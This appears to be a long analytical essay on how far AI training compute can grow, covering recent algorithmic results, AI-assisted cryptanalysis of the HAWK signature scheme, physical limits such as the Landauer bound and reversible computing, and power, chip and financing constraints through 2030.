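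The Fourier transform splits a signal into its component frequencies. In October, OpenAI published a method for computing it slightly faster than n log n. Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that OpenAI proved in November that about n √(log n) operations are enough and that circuits of the standard linear type can't use fewer. A method for multiplying whole numbers, also from October, takes very slightly fewer than n log n steps. thezvi calls it perhaps the most shocking of the results, though not practical.

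Matrix multiplication, which combines two square grids of numbers into a third, accounts for much of the computation in AI. Its exponent describes how quickly the number of steps grows with the side of the grid. In October OpenAI showed that the exponent can be as low as 2.25, or as close to that as you like. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the company claims in a November preprint to prove that no exact algorithm can go lower. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun contradicts this, claiming that the best exponent is 2. The exponent was already below 2.372 before October, so the advance is about threefold for grids of side 10,000, and the older record-setting methods have constants too large for practical use. thezvi reports that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. OpenAI's lower bound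 applies only to exact multiplication, so it does not rule out faster approximate methods.

None of these results changes how much computing power practical tasks need today, but they weaken the argument that AI won't do something by 2035 because experts believe it is computationally hard. A forecaster who makes this argument should estimate the probability that the experts are right, and that estimate should be lower than it would have been before October 2026.

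### When a better method breaks a code

Codebreaking is where a mathematical discovery could soonest change what is feasible. Gwern's point about typical cases helps an attacker less here, because code designers choose problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case.

The clearest example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers at the company used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find a much faster attack on HAWK in July 2026. HAWK hides its secret in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Two mathematicians had already shown that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice could work in roughly half as many dimensions, but they had not found one. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme*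 (2026) reports that Claude found such a symmetry and developed the attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000.

On HAWK-256, a small version published as a target for such attacks, the estimated work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The new attack takes less than four hours on a single 96-core server. At the same speed per step, the old attack would have taken about 28,000 years. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that an attack like this is easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys.

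For HAWK-512, one of the versions meant for real use, the estimate fell from 2^150 basic operations to 2^108. This cut the time the gigawatt site would need from about 45 million billion years to about 10,000 years, so this version is still impractical to break. But the improvement equals a 4-trillionfold increase in computing power, which would take about 23 years at the recent growth rate of training runs. The attack remains exponential, so the designers could restore the old margin with larger keys.

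The same project also sped up an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, by 200 to 800 times. That attack works only on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and it needs an impractical amount of specially chosen text. Even an 800-fold speedup is equivalent to shortening the key by less than ten bits.

In a more serious case, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They say the weaknesses have always existed, are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move to those standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not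 Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a report that the findings don't break a common form of RSA. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't calculate how much computing power an attack would now need.

A secret may have to last for decades. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes a warning from America's National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If a message sent today has to stay secret until 2045, its sender needs a cipher that will withstand the computers and mathematical methods available by then.

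## What physics allows

A better algorithm can greatly reduce the work a problem requires, but a physical machine must do the rest, and physics limits any machine, however well designed. The most useful limits concern energy, because they set the maximum number of operations possible with a given amount of energy.

### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off heat when it erases information. The least heat it can give off for each erased bit, the Landauer limit, is

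E = k × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) explains why erasing information produces heat. The laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same state. If a computer resets a memory cell to 0 regardless of whether it held 0 or 1, the difference between those two cases must survive somewhere else, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Ordinary logic erases information all the time. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

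An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, according to Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. (CMOS is the standard technology for making chips.) The distance from there to the Landauer limit depends on how many bits each operation erases. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a very efficient chip has to switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for one operation on 4-bit numbers. The low figure assumes a bare multiplier of about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch each time. The high figure allows for ten times as much circuitry, nearly all of it switching. A 16-bit multiplication takes about sixteen times as many switches as a 4-bit one. If each switch erases one bit, the ceilings are:

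| Bits erased per 16-bit operation | Ceiling (operations per joule) | Room above the H100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^20 | 250 million times |
| 480 (30 × 16) | 7 × 10^17 | 500,000 times |
| 48,000 (3,000 × 16) | 7 × 10^15 | 5,000 times |

The top row is unrealistic, since multiplying two 16-bit numbers involves far more than one bit. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) undercounts erased bits by much more. It counts only 12 for each token a language model produces, although a model with 405 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, and so it finds a gap of 10^19 between the Landauer limit and current hardware. Counting 12 bits makes sense only for a machine that never erases its intermediate results, and today's AI chips erase them constantly.

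### How much better today's kind of chip can get

Conventional chips will probably stop improving well before they reach the Landauer limit. A transistor that stored a bit with the minimum energy would often flip by accident, and Ho and colleagues think that reliable storage needs ten to a hundred times more. Chips also spend energy charging the wires between transistors. The energy per operation is therefore

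E = energy per switch × number of switches + C × V²

where C is the electrical capacitance of the wires the chip has to charge and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range and drew thousands of random combinations. The typical result was a ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for 4-bit numbers, or 2.9 × 10^14 for 16-bit numbers, about 200 times better than the H100. The spread of results suggests a roughly two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between 40 and 1,000 times.

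The formula comes from physics, but the ranges for its inputs are based on engineering judgement. For example, they allow the capacitance of a given length of wire to fall as much as tenfold, although it barely changed between 2007 and 2022.

The energy efficiency of AI chips has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, room for a 200-fold improvement would run out in about 21 years. Transistors seem to be improving more slowly. Lee reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (2026) that the chip technology IBM announced in June 2026 is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than the one it presented in 2021. That amounts to a doubling every six or seven years, so the rest of the efficiency gains have to come from better chip designs and lower-precision arithmetic.

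A limit on energy efficiency also sets a minimum price for computation. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000 and would use about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years, so buyers cared mainly about the price of the chip. But even if chips were free, a dollar's worth of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would buy at most about 10^22 operations at the 16-bit ceiling. Davidson's median requirement for AGI, 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, would then cost $100 trillion in electricity, roughly a year of the world's economic output. Cotra's highest estimate, the 10^41 FLOP of animal evolution, would take half a million years of the world's present energy use. Davidson and Cotra both expected better algorithms to greatly reduce these requirements, and without that reduction the energy needed would be impractical.

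### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps, meaning that the state before each step can always be worked out from the state after it. For example, the reversible Toffoli gate has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and no information is lost. A reversible computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the computation backwards to clear its memory. It needs more memory and more steps than an ordinary computer, but in principle it can produce arbitrarily little heat.

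In practice, reversible chips also need a gentler way of moving electric charge. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, compares the two methods. An ordinary circuit loses ½CV² each time it charges a component, however slowly it does so. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually and later returns the charge to the power supply, losing only

E = (RC / t) × CV²

where R is the resistance and t is the time the voltage takes to rise. If t is 100 times RC, the loss is one-fiftieth of the ordinary one. Taking twice as long halves the loss again, until leakage, which grows with time, cancels the gain. Designers therefore give up about as much speed as they save in energy, and need more chips to do the same work in the same time.

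Ordinary switching uses about a million times the Landauer limit. According to Thornton, an adiabatic circuit that erases a bit loses the full switching energy because it has no path for returning the charge. Reversible logic can therefore save energy at today's switching energies, long before chips approach the Landauer limit.

Reversible hardware is at an early stage. In August 2025 the London company Vaire tested a reversible chip called Ice River that used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. At its usual pace of progress, the industry achieves the same saving in about a year and a half. Vaire's technology chief, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company had kept the logic on its first chip simple and unoptimised to concentrate on the circuit that recycles the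 energy (*vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*). Vaire says on its website that it has a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years".

About a dozen research programmes have built adiabatic test chips, but none has led to a commercial product, as DeBenedictis recounts in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026). He blames the inductors, which store energy between uses but lose too much of it. Superconducting inductors might solve this. One layer would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but converting a leading AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds. DeBenedictis also told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

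Other designs work only at very low temperatures. In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) proposes computing with the spins of single electrons. With the losses assumed for an existing device, each operation would use about a hundred times the Landauer limit at 4 K (about −269 °C), and an improved design could use less than the limit. In *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, Amir (2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the limit to flip at about the same temperature.

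Cooling a computer lowers the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but refrigeration uses at least as much energy as this saves. The limit is 71 times lower at 4.2 K than at 300 K, and even a perfect refrigerator needs 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 K to a room at 300 K. Adding the original joule makes 71, so the minimum for the whole system is the same as at room temperature. Real refrigerators need several times more work.

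Thermodynamic computing, which uses random thermal noise in the calculation instead of suppressing it, could also be more efficient than conventional chips. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports that a design from the company Extropic and MIT could be up to 10,000 times more efficient for certain AI tasks, though the researchers have only simulated it so far. Such a machine could exceed the 200-fold ceiling without breaking any law of physics, because that ceiling covers only conventional digital chips.

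### How fast a joule can compute

A perfect reversible computer could go on calculating with the same energy for ever, so heat wouldn't limit its total output. Its speed would still have a limit. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann proposed that a computer of mass m can process at most

mc² / h bits per second

where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. This is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. Physicists later criticised the derivation, partly because it misread the uncertainty principle as a limit on how quickly one can measure energy.

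Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, gave the idea a firmer basis in 1998. They proved that a quantum system with average energy E, counted from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

t = h / 4E

to change into a state that one can reliably tell apart from the first. Quantum theory describes the system as a sum of waves, one for each energy it might have, and high-energy waves oscillate faster. The new state is fully distinct from the old one when the waves cancel out in a comparison of the two. Earlier bounds used the spread of the energies, which left open the possibility that a system with little energy but a wide spread could change arbitrarily fast. Margolus and Levitin showed that the waves can't cancel before h/4E, whatever the spread. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) finds that only a narrow class of states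 can reach this speed exactly.

A system that runs through a long series of different states can reach only half this rate, so adding one joule to a computer adds at most 3 × 10^33 operations per second. The computer has to contain that joule but does not have to lose it, whereas the Landauer limit concerns energy lost as heat.

Lloyd applied the theorem to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on about 10^31 bits. Its temperature would be about 600 million degrees, and it would resemble a nuclear explosion. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors could take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power output of the sun.

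A computer made of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atom, could in theory reach about 10^40 operations per second. But input and output would be slow. Reading even 10^23 bits one at a time, at 10^12 bits per second, would take thousands of years. Lloyd stresses that nothing guarantees anyone will ever reach these limits. They show only what known physics allows, and no one has a design for a machine that would reach them.

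*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) adds physical limits on computing to models of runaway self-improvement. A machine with finite power can erase only so many bits per second, and one with finite energy can perform only so many operations. So a growth curve that reaches infinity in month 18, like Bostrom's, can't describe a real machine's computing power all the way to month 18.

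### How soon growth would reach the ceilings

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses much the same budget formula as in the first section to estimate how much computation a whole civilisation's energy supply could support. At today's efficiency of about 10^12 operations per joule, all the energy people now use would support 2 × 10^25 operations per second. Sharma assumes a human brain performs 10^16 operations per second, give or take a factor of about ten, so this equals some two billion brains.

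Sharma then extends the growth in training compute from a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 to 2035. In the most optimistic scenario, compute grows tenfold every year, or a billionfold in total. If the energy for a training run grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000, efficiency would have to improve by a factor of one million to ten million, to 10^18 or 10^19 operations per joule. The Landauer limit would allow each operation to erase at most about 350 bits at 10^18 operations per joule, and only 35 at 10^19. A bare 4-bit multiplier might just stay within these limits, but the 480 bits assumed above for a 16-bit operation would exceed both. Sharma calls the scenario a stress test and says it would need reversible computing or very cold machines. A chart in the same paper puts the scenario at only 10^15 operations per joule, at which the training run would use about half of the world's yearly energy.

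The comparison with the Landauer limit is a calculation, but the tenfold yearly growth is an assumption that no historical trend supports. Sharma considers the two slower scenarios, with growth of 3.5 and 4.2 times a year, feasible. Even these seem optimistic, because they need efficiency to improve 100-fold or 1,000-fold in nine years. At the measured pace of a doubling every 2.7 years, it would improve only tenfold.

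Two other papers from 2026 look at the heat that energy use leaves behind. Almost every joule that a computer uses ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, assume that energy use grows at a constant rate r, which gives

years until a limit = k / r

where k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present energy use. By their calculation, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C once energy use had grown about 22,000-fold, for which k is 10. At 15 per cent a year this takes 67 years. At the 2.1 per cent that the world averaged between 1964 and 2024, it takes nearly five centuries.

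The formula is sound, but its result of 67 years is an extrapolation and probably should not be taken as a forecast. The 15 per cent is the recent growth rate of data centres, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all 633 exajoules (billion billion joules) that the world uses in a year. If it applied only to data centres, which used about 1.5 exajoules in 2024, the same limit would be about 107 years away, just 40 years later, because the growth is exponential. The boiling point is also an odd limit to choose. On the same simple model of the Earth, waste heat would cause one degree of warming at about 95 times today's energy use, which 15 per cent annual growth would reach in about 30 years.

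Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that the Earth's capacity to shed heat will be AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades. They count fossil and nuclear energy as new heat, but not solar and wind power, because these redirect energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. The paper sketches four possible paths, depending on whether people use the energy that AI saves elsewhere to run more AI. It gives no figure for the Earth's heat limit, so it can't support a claim about decades. All human energy use is now about one six-thousandth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and data centres account for about a four-hundredth of that energy use. Waste heat could become a bottleneck only after much more growth, and other shortages might well end that growth sooner.

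Exponential growth in physical computing has to end, and a generous calculation gives a rough date. If one training run could use all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year, at 7 × 10^17 operations per joule, it would perform about 4 × 10^42 FLOP. Training runs would reach that size in 29 years if they started from 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and kept growing by the recent factor of 3.6 a year. A forecast that extends this trend beyond the 2050s therefore depends on either reversible computers or energy from space.

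### Trying every combination

Physical limits are enough to rule out brute-force search on large enough problems. The table shows the largest number of on/off switches, n, for which a machine could try all 2^n settings in a year, if each trial took one operation on today's chips or one bit erasure at the Landauer limit.

| Energy supply | Today's chips | Landauer limit at 300 K |
| --- | --- | --- |
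| One gigawatt | 94 | 123 |
| All the energy people now use | 108 | 137 |
| All the sunlight reaching the Earth | 122 | 150 |
| The sun's entire output | 153 | 181 |

Using the sun's entire output, about 4 × 10^17 gigawatts, would raise n by less than 60. A reversible computer could exceed the right-hand column, but even a machine with the mass of the sun, running at the ultimate laptop's speed per kilogram, could try every combination of only about 294 switches in a year. Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the universe began, enough for 398 switches. A quantum computer needs only about 2^(n/2) steps for such a search, which would roughly double these values of n. Solving the problem for larger n would require a method that avoids trying every combination.

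Most AI forecasts involve far smaller amounts of computation. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics evidently allows a mind of that ability to run on very little power. Training such a system may take far more energy than running it. But if chips reached the 200-fold ceiling, a gigawatt site using its full power could complete a training run of 10^30 FLOP, thousands of times larger than those of 2026, in 40 days. With today's chips, the same run would take about 32 years.

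## How much power, chips and money can supply by 2030

Electricity supply, chip production and funding will constrain training runs long before physical limits do. How much of each is available by 2030 will determine how much compute is available for training this decade.

### From a gigawatt to a training run

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI puts its peak demand at 1,700 watts including its share of other processors, networking, cooling and power distribution, so a gigawatt can run about 590,000 H100s. The first section assumed one kilowatt per chip, which is too low for an H100 but closer to what newer, more efficient chips need to supply the same computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, with as much computing power as about 1.7 million H100s, or roughly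 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt.

Suppose that a one-gigawatt site has 700,000 H100-equivalents and gives them all to one training run for 10^7 seconds, which is just under four months. If the chips reach 40 per cent of their peak speed, then:

training compute = 700,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 10^7 s ≈ 3 × 10^27 FLOP

The peak speed here is for 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so at that precision the site would supply about 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The difference affects comparisons between sites because Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed. A run of 10^29 FLOP would need about 18 such sites at 8-bit precision, or about 36 at 16-bit.

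### Four constraints on the training runs of 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP used for GPT-4, from 2023. Epoch looked at four things that might prevent this growth. For each one, it estimated what a single developer could get by 2030, then calculated the largest run that would allow.

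| Constraint | What might be available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across a network of American sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within training | (a limit on speed, not a supply) | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

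The researchers based their power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but they expected three changes to limit its power demand. Chips would become four times more energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and training would last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or some 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States were then using about 20 gigawatts.

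Whether one company could get 6 gigawatts depends heavily on how fast data-centre capacity grows. The study assumed that American capacity would grow by 15 per cent a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90, and that uses other than AI would take 60 of those. If the largest company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and devoted 80 per cent of its share to one run, the run would get about 8. But the 30 gigawatts is a fairly small difference between two large guesses, so a small change in either guess would change it a lot. With growth of 10 per cent a year, about 11 gigawatts would be left for AI, and with 20 per cent, about 59.

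The data limit follows from the formula in the first section, 6 × P × D. A common rule of thumb is that a model should have about 20 tokens of training data (D) for each parameter (P), so P is D/20 and training compute is 0.3 × D². For 400 trillion tokens, this gives about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, close to the lower figure in the table. Because compute rises with the square of the data, fifty times as many tokens would support a training run 2,500 times as large. The study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words and that images, audio and video might triple the supply. Text written by AI models is another possible source.

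The fourth constraint is that training happens in sequence. Each batch of data passes forward through the model's layers one after another, then backward to calculate how to adjust the parameters, before the next batch starts. Bigger batches mean fewer rounds, but they help less and less beyond a certain size. This limits how much computation fits into a few months, however many chips a developer has. By this estimate, the limit is well above what power and chips would allow.

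The researchers concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would limit their size first, followed by chips. They left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

### Later estimates

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, comes to a similar conclusion. It projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will take a thousand times as much training compute as the largest when it was written, using clusters that cost about $200 billion. It finds no compelling reason why growth should stop before then. It lists a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible causes of a slowdown.

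A comparison in that report suggests that the trend can't last long after 2030. Training compute had been growing fourfold to fivefold a year, while the world's installed AI computing capacity was growing only 2.3-fold. A leading training run used about 2.5 per cent of that capacity while it ran. If all the growth in training runs came from using more chips, that share would nearly double each year and pass 70 per cent after five years. If runs also got 1.4 times longer each year, the share would reach only about 13 per cent, but there are reasons to think that runs will soon stop getting longer.

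A study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which American utilities fund, and Epoch AI estimates that one leading training run could need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Much of this range could come from uncertainty about efficiency. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that lasts seven months at 40 per cent of peak 8-bit speed needs about 14 million H100-equivalents. These would draw 15 gigawatts at OpenAI's 2025 ratio of power to H100-equivalents, but only 6 gigawatts if chips were as efficient as the 2024 study expected.

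The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by some thirty governments, finds that chips and energy are unlikely to stop current growth before 2030 if investment continues. Continued investment is a large assumption. This and similar findings are also less independent of each other than they look, because so many of the public measurements of AI infrastructure come from one organisation.

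### Why growth might slow down

**Lead times.** The lead time is the delay between deciding to build computing capacity and being able to use it, and it grows with the size of the project. A company that wants a few hundred chips can rent them today. One that wants tens of millions may have to wait for somebody to build a chip factory. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the delays as follows:

| Investment in computing | What the company has to wait for | Lead time |
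| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About six months |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

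The argument is that investors, unsure of the returns, will pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next one. Each delay then also holds up the decision that follows it, whereas investors who were certain of the returns could order everything at once and wait only for the slowest item. On this account, every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time, although a much smaller effect is also plausible. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing capacity in 2025, growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that pace it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, or about 2035 with the longer delays.

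So far, companies have moved faster than this. One example in the 2025 argument was Hyperion, a Meta site of more than 1.5 gigawatts, due in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, Epoch AI expected it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, although the two dates may refer to different stages of the project. OpenAI's president also testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the previous year's amount, compared with growth of 2.2 times in the projection. But no AI developer has yet reached the level of investment at which, in the table, new chip factories become the bottleneck.

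**The length of a training run.** Leading language models have taken about 1.4 times longer to train each year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. A developer who starts today is stuck with today's chips and methods, while a rival who waits can use better ones. Suppose that improvements in chips and algorithms multiply the effective compute that a given budget buys by G every year. A run that starts T years before a fixed finishing date then achieves an amount proportional to

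T × G^(−T)

which is greatest when T = 1 / ln G. Starting earlier gives the run more time but worse tools. If chips get 1.35 times better value each year and algorithms get three times better, G is about 4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Faster algorithmic progress would make it shorter still.

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate. The limit on run length also makes one case in the 2024 study less plausible, because its 5-gigawatt campus reached 2 × 10^29 FLOP only by training for more than 300 days.

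**Memory and packaging.** An AI chip's logic die, which does the arithmetic, needs a fast supply of data. The data comes from high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and connect to it through thousands of tiny wires in a shared base. Assembling these parts is called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, with logic dies in sufficient supply. The 2024 study had identified the same two bottlenecks.

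These shortages have limited production, but it is still growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the roughly 20 million that all companies had sold by the end of 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, plans to make packages in 2028 with two and a half times the area of those in 2026. A forecaster who expects memory or packaging to stop growth before 2030 needs to explain why such plans will fail.

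**Money.** Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Their capital spending had been growing by 70 per cent a year, but their operating cash flow by only 23 per cent. In June 2026 Epoch AI extended both trends and projected that capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of that year.

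Five large technology companies had $230 billion of capital spending in a single quarter, against $199 billion of operating cash flow, according to Binance Research figures cited in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*. Four of the five spent 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Microsoft still had cash left over, but it had also spent less than planned because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, according to 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. The same article cites a forecast by the rating agency S&P that the cash flow of six large AI builders will recover only by 2029.

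If spending and cash flow both kept growing at those rates for another three years, the five companies would spend about three times what their operations bring in and would need about $3 trillion a year from other sources. That looks unlikely unless AI earns far more than it does now.

Companies normally spend more than they take in during a building boom, and these companies are profitable and can borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. Both views can be right, since the next two years of construction may be affordable even if the trend to 2030 is not.

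Money probably deserves more attention than the other constraints because so much of the growth depends on it. When spending on chips grows 1.7 times a year and the capacity each dollar buys grows 1.35 times, the amount of capacity added each year grows about 2.3 times. If spending stopped growing, that amount would grow by only about 35 per cent a year.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

People often quote one growth rate when they need another. Epoch AI measures the combined capacity of all AI chips sold each quarter, which grew sixfold in 2023 and has grown more slowly since. The largest single data centre is measured separately, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives different doubling times for its computing capacity and its power.

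| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest site, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest site, since mid-2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity, 2023 to 2025 | about 4 times | 6 months |

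The largest site's computing capacity grows faster than its power use because each new generation of chips does more computing per watt. It can also grow faster than world chip sales for a while, if companies put more of their chips in one place. OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster than both the largest site's capacity and world chip sales because the company took a larger share of the world's supply.

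Growth of this last kind has to end. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, together have a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They would have two-fifths after two and a half years and about four-fifths after five. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the whole industry could expand. For them to keep quadrupling their computing power, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with chips getting cheaper. If that spending were $1 trillion in 2027, three doublings would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 or 8 per cent of current annual world output.

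The largest site in late 2026 is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects nothing much larger until the second half of 2027, when a site called Goodnight should reach 2 million in October and one in Cedar Rapids 3.5 million in November. Hyperion should follow with 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch AI describes this as a return to the trend, but growth of 3.3 times a year would have produced a site of about 5.3 million by then, so Hyperion would be about 30 per cent below that even if it opened on time. The trend is based on only ten record-holders, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

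With the same assumptions as before and 8-bit arithmetic, Hyperion could complete a run of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, a seventh of the 2 × 10^29 in the 2024 study. If the computing power of the largest site then kept growing 3.3 times a year, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by the autumn of 2029. At 2.3 times a year, it would be possible by the spring of 2030. The 2024 estimate still looks attainable, but only if the projected sites open on time and their successors are even larger.

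Power supply may limit how fast training runs grow. A run that uses one gigawatt, with demand doubling every ten months, would need 12 gigawatts in three years. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that training on a single site or local grid was unlikely to exceed 10 gigawatts. A developer can spread a run across several regions, and the study found that the data links between sites probably wouldn't be a major obstacle. Nobody has yet demonstrated this for a run of the largest size.

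Developers may not use such a budget for training. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, as the first section mentioned, and Colossus 2 could supply that much in under three days at either precision. Developers evidently have other uses for their chips, and better methods have let them get more from less compute. An estimate of the largest feasible run in 2030 is therefore an upper limit, and companies' actual runs will probably be smaller.

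### A smaller budget in Inner Mongolia

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, mainly from satellite images and company disclosures, that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Its computing capacity is about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. Land clearing began in October 2023, the first AI building opened in June 2025, and two more followed in May and August 2026. Another should open in December 2026 and one more in early 2028.

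| | Horinger | Largest American site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity in autumn 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1.1 million (Colossus 2) |
| Training run in 10^7 seconds (FLOP) | 6 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^27 |
| Capacity expected in early 2028 | 141,000 | 3.7 million (Hyperion) |
| Training run in 10^7 seconds (FLOP) | 1 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^28 |

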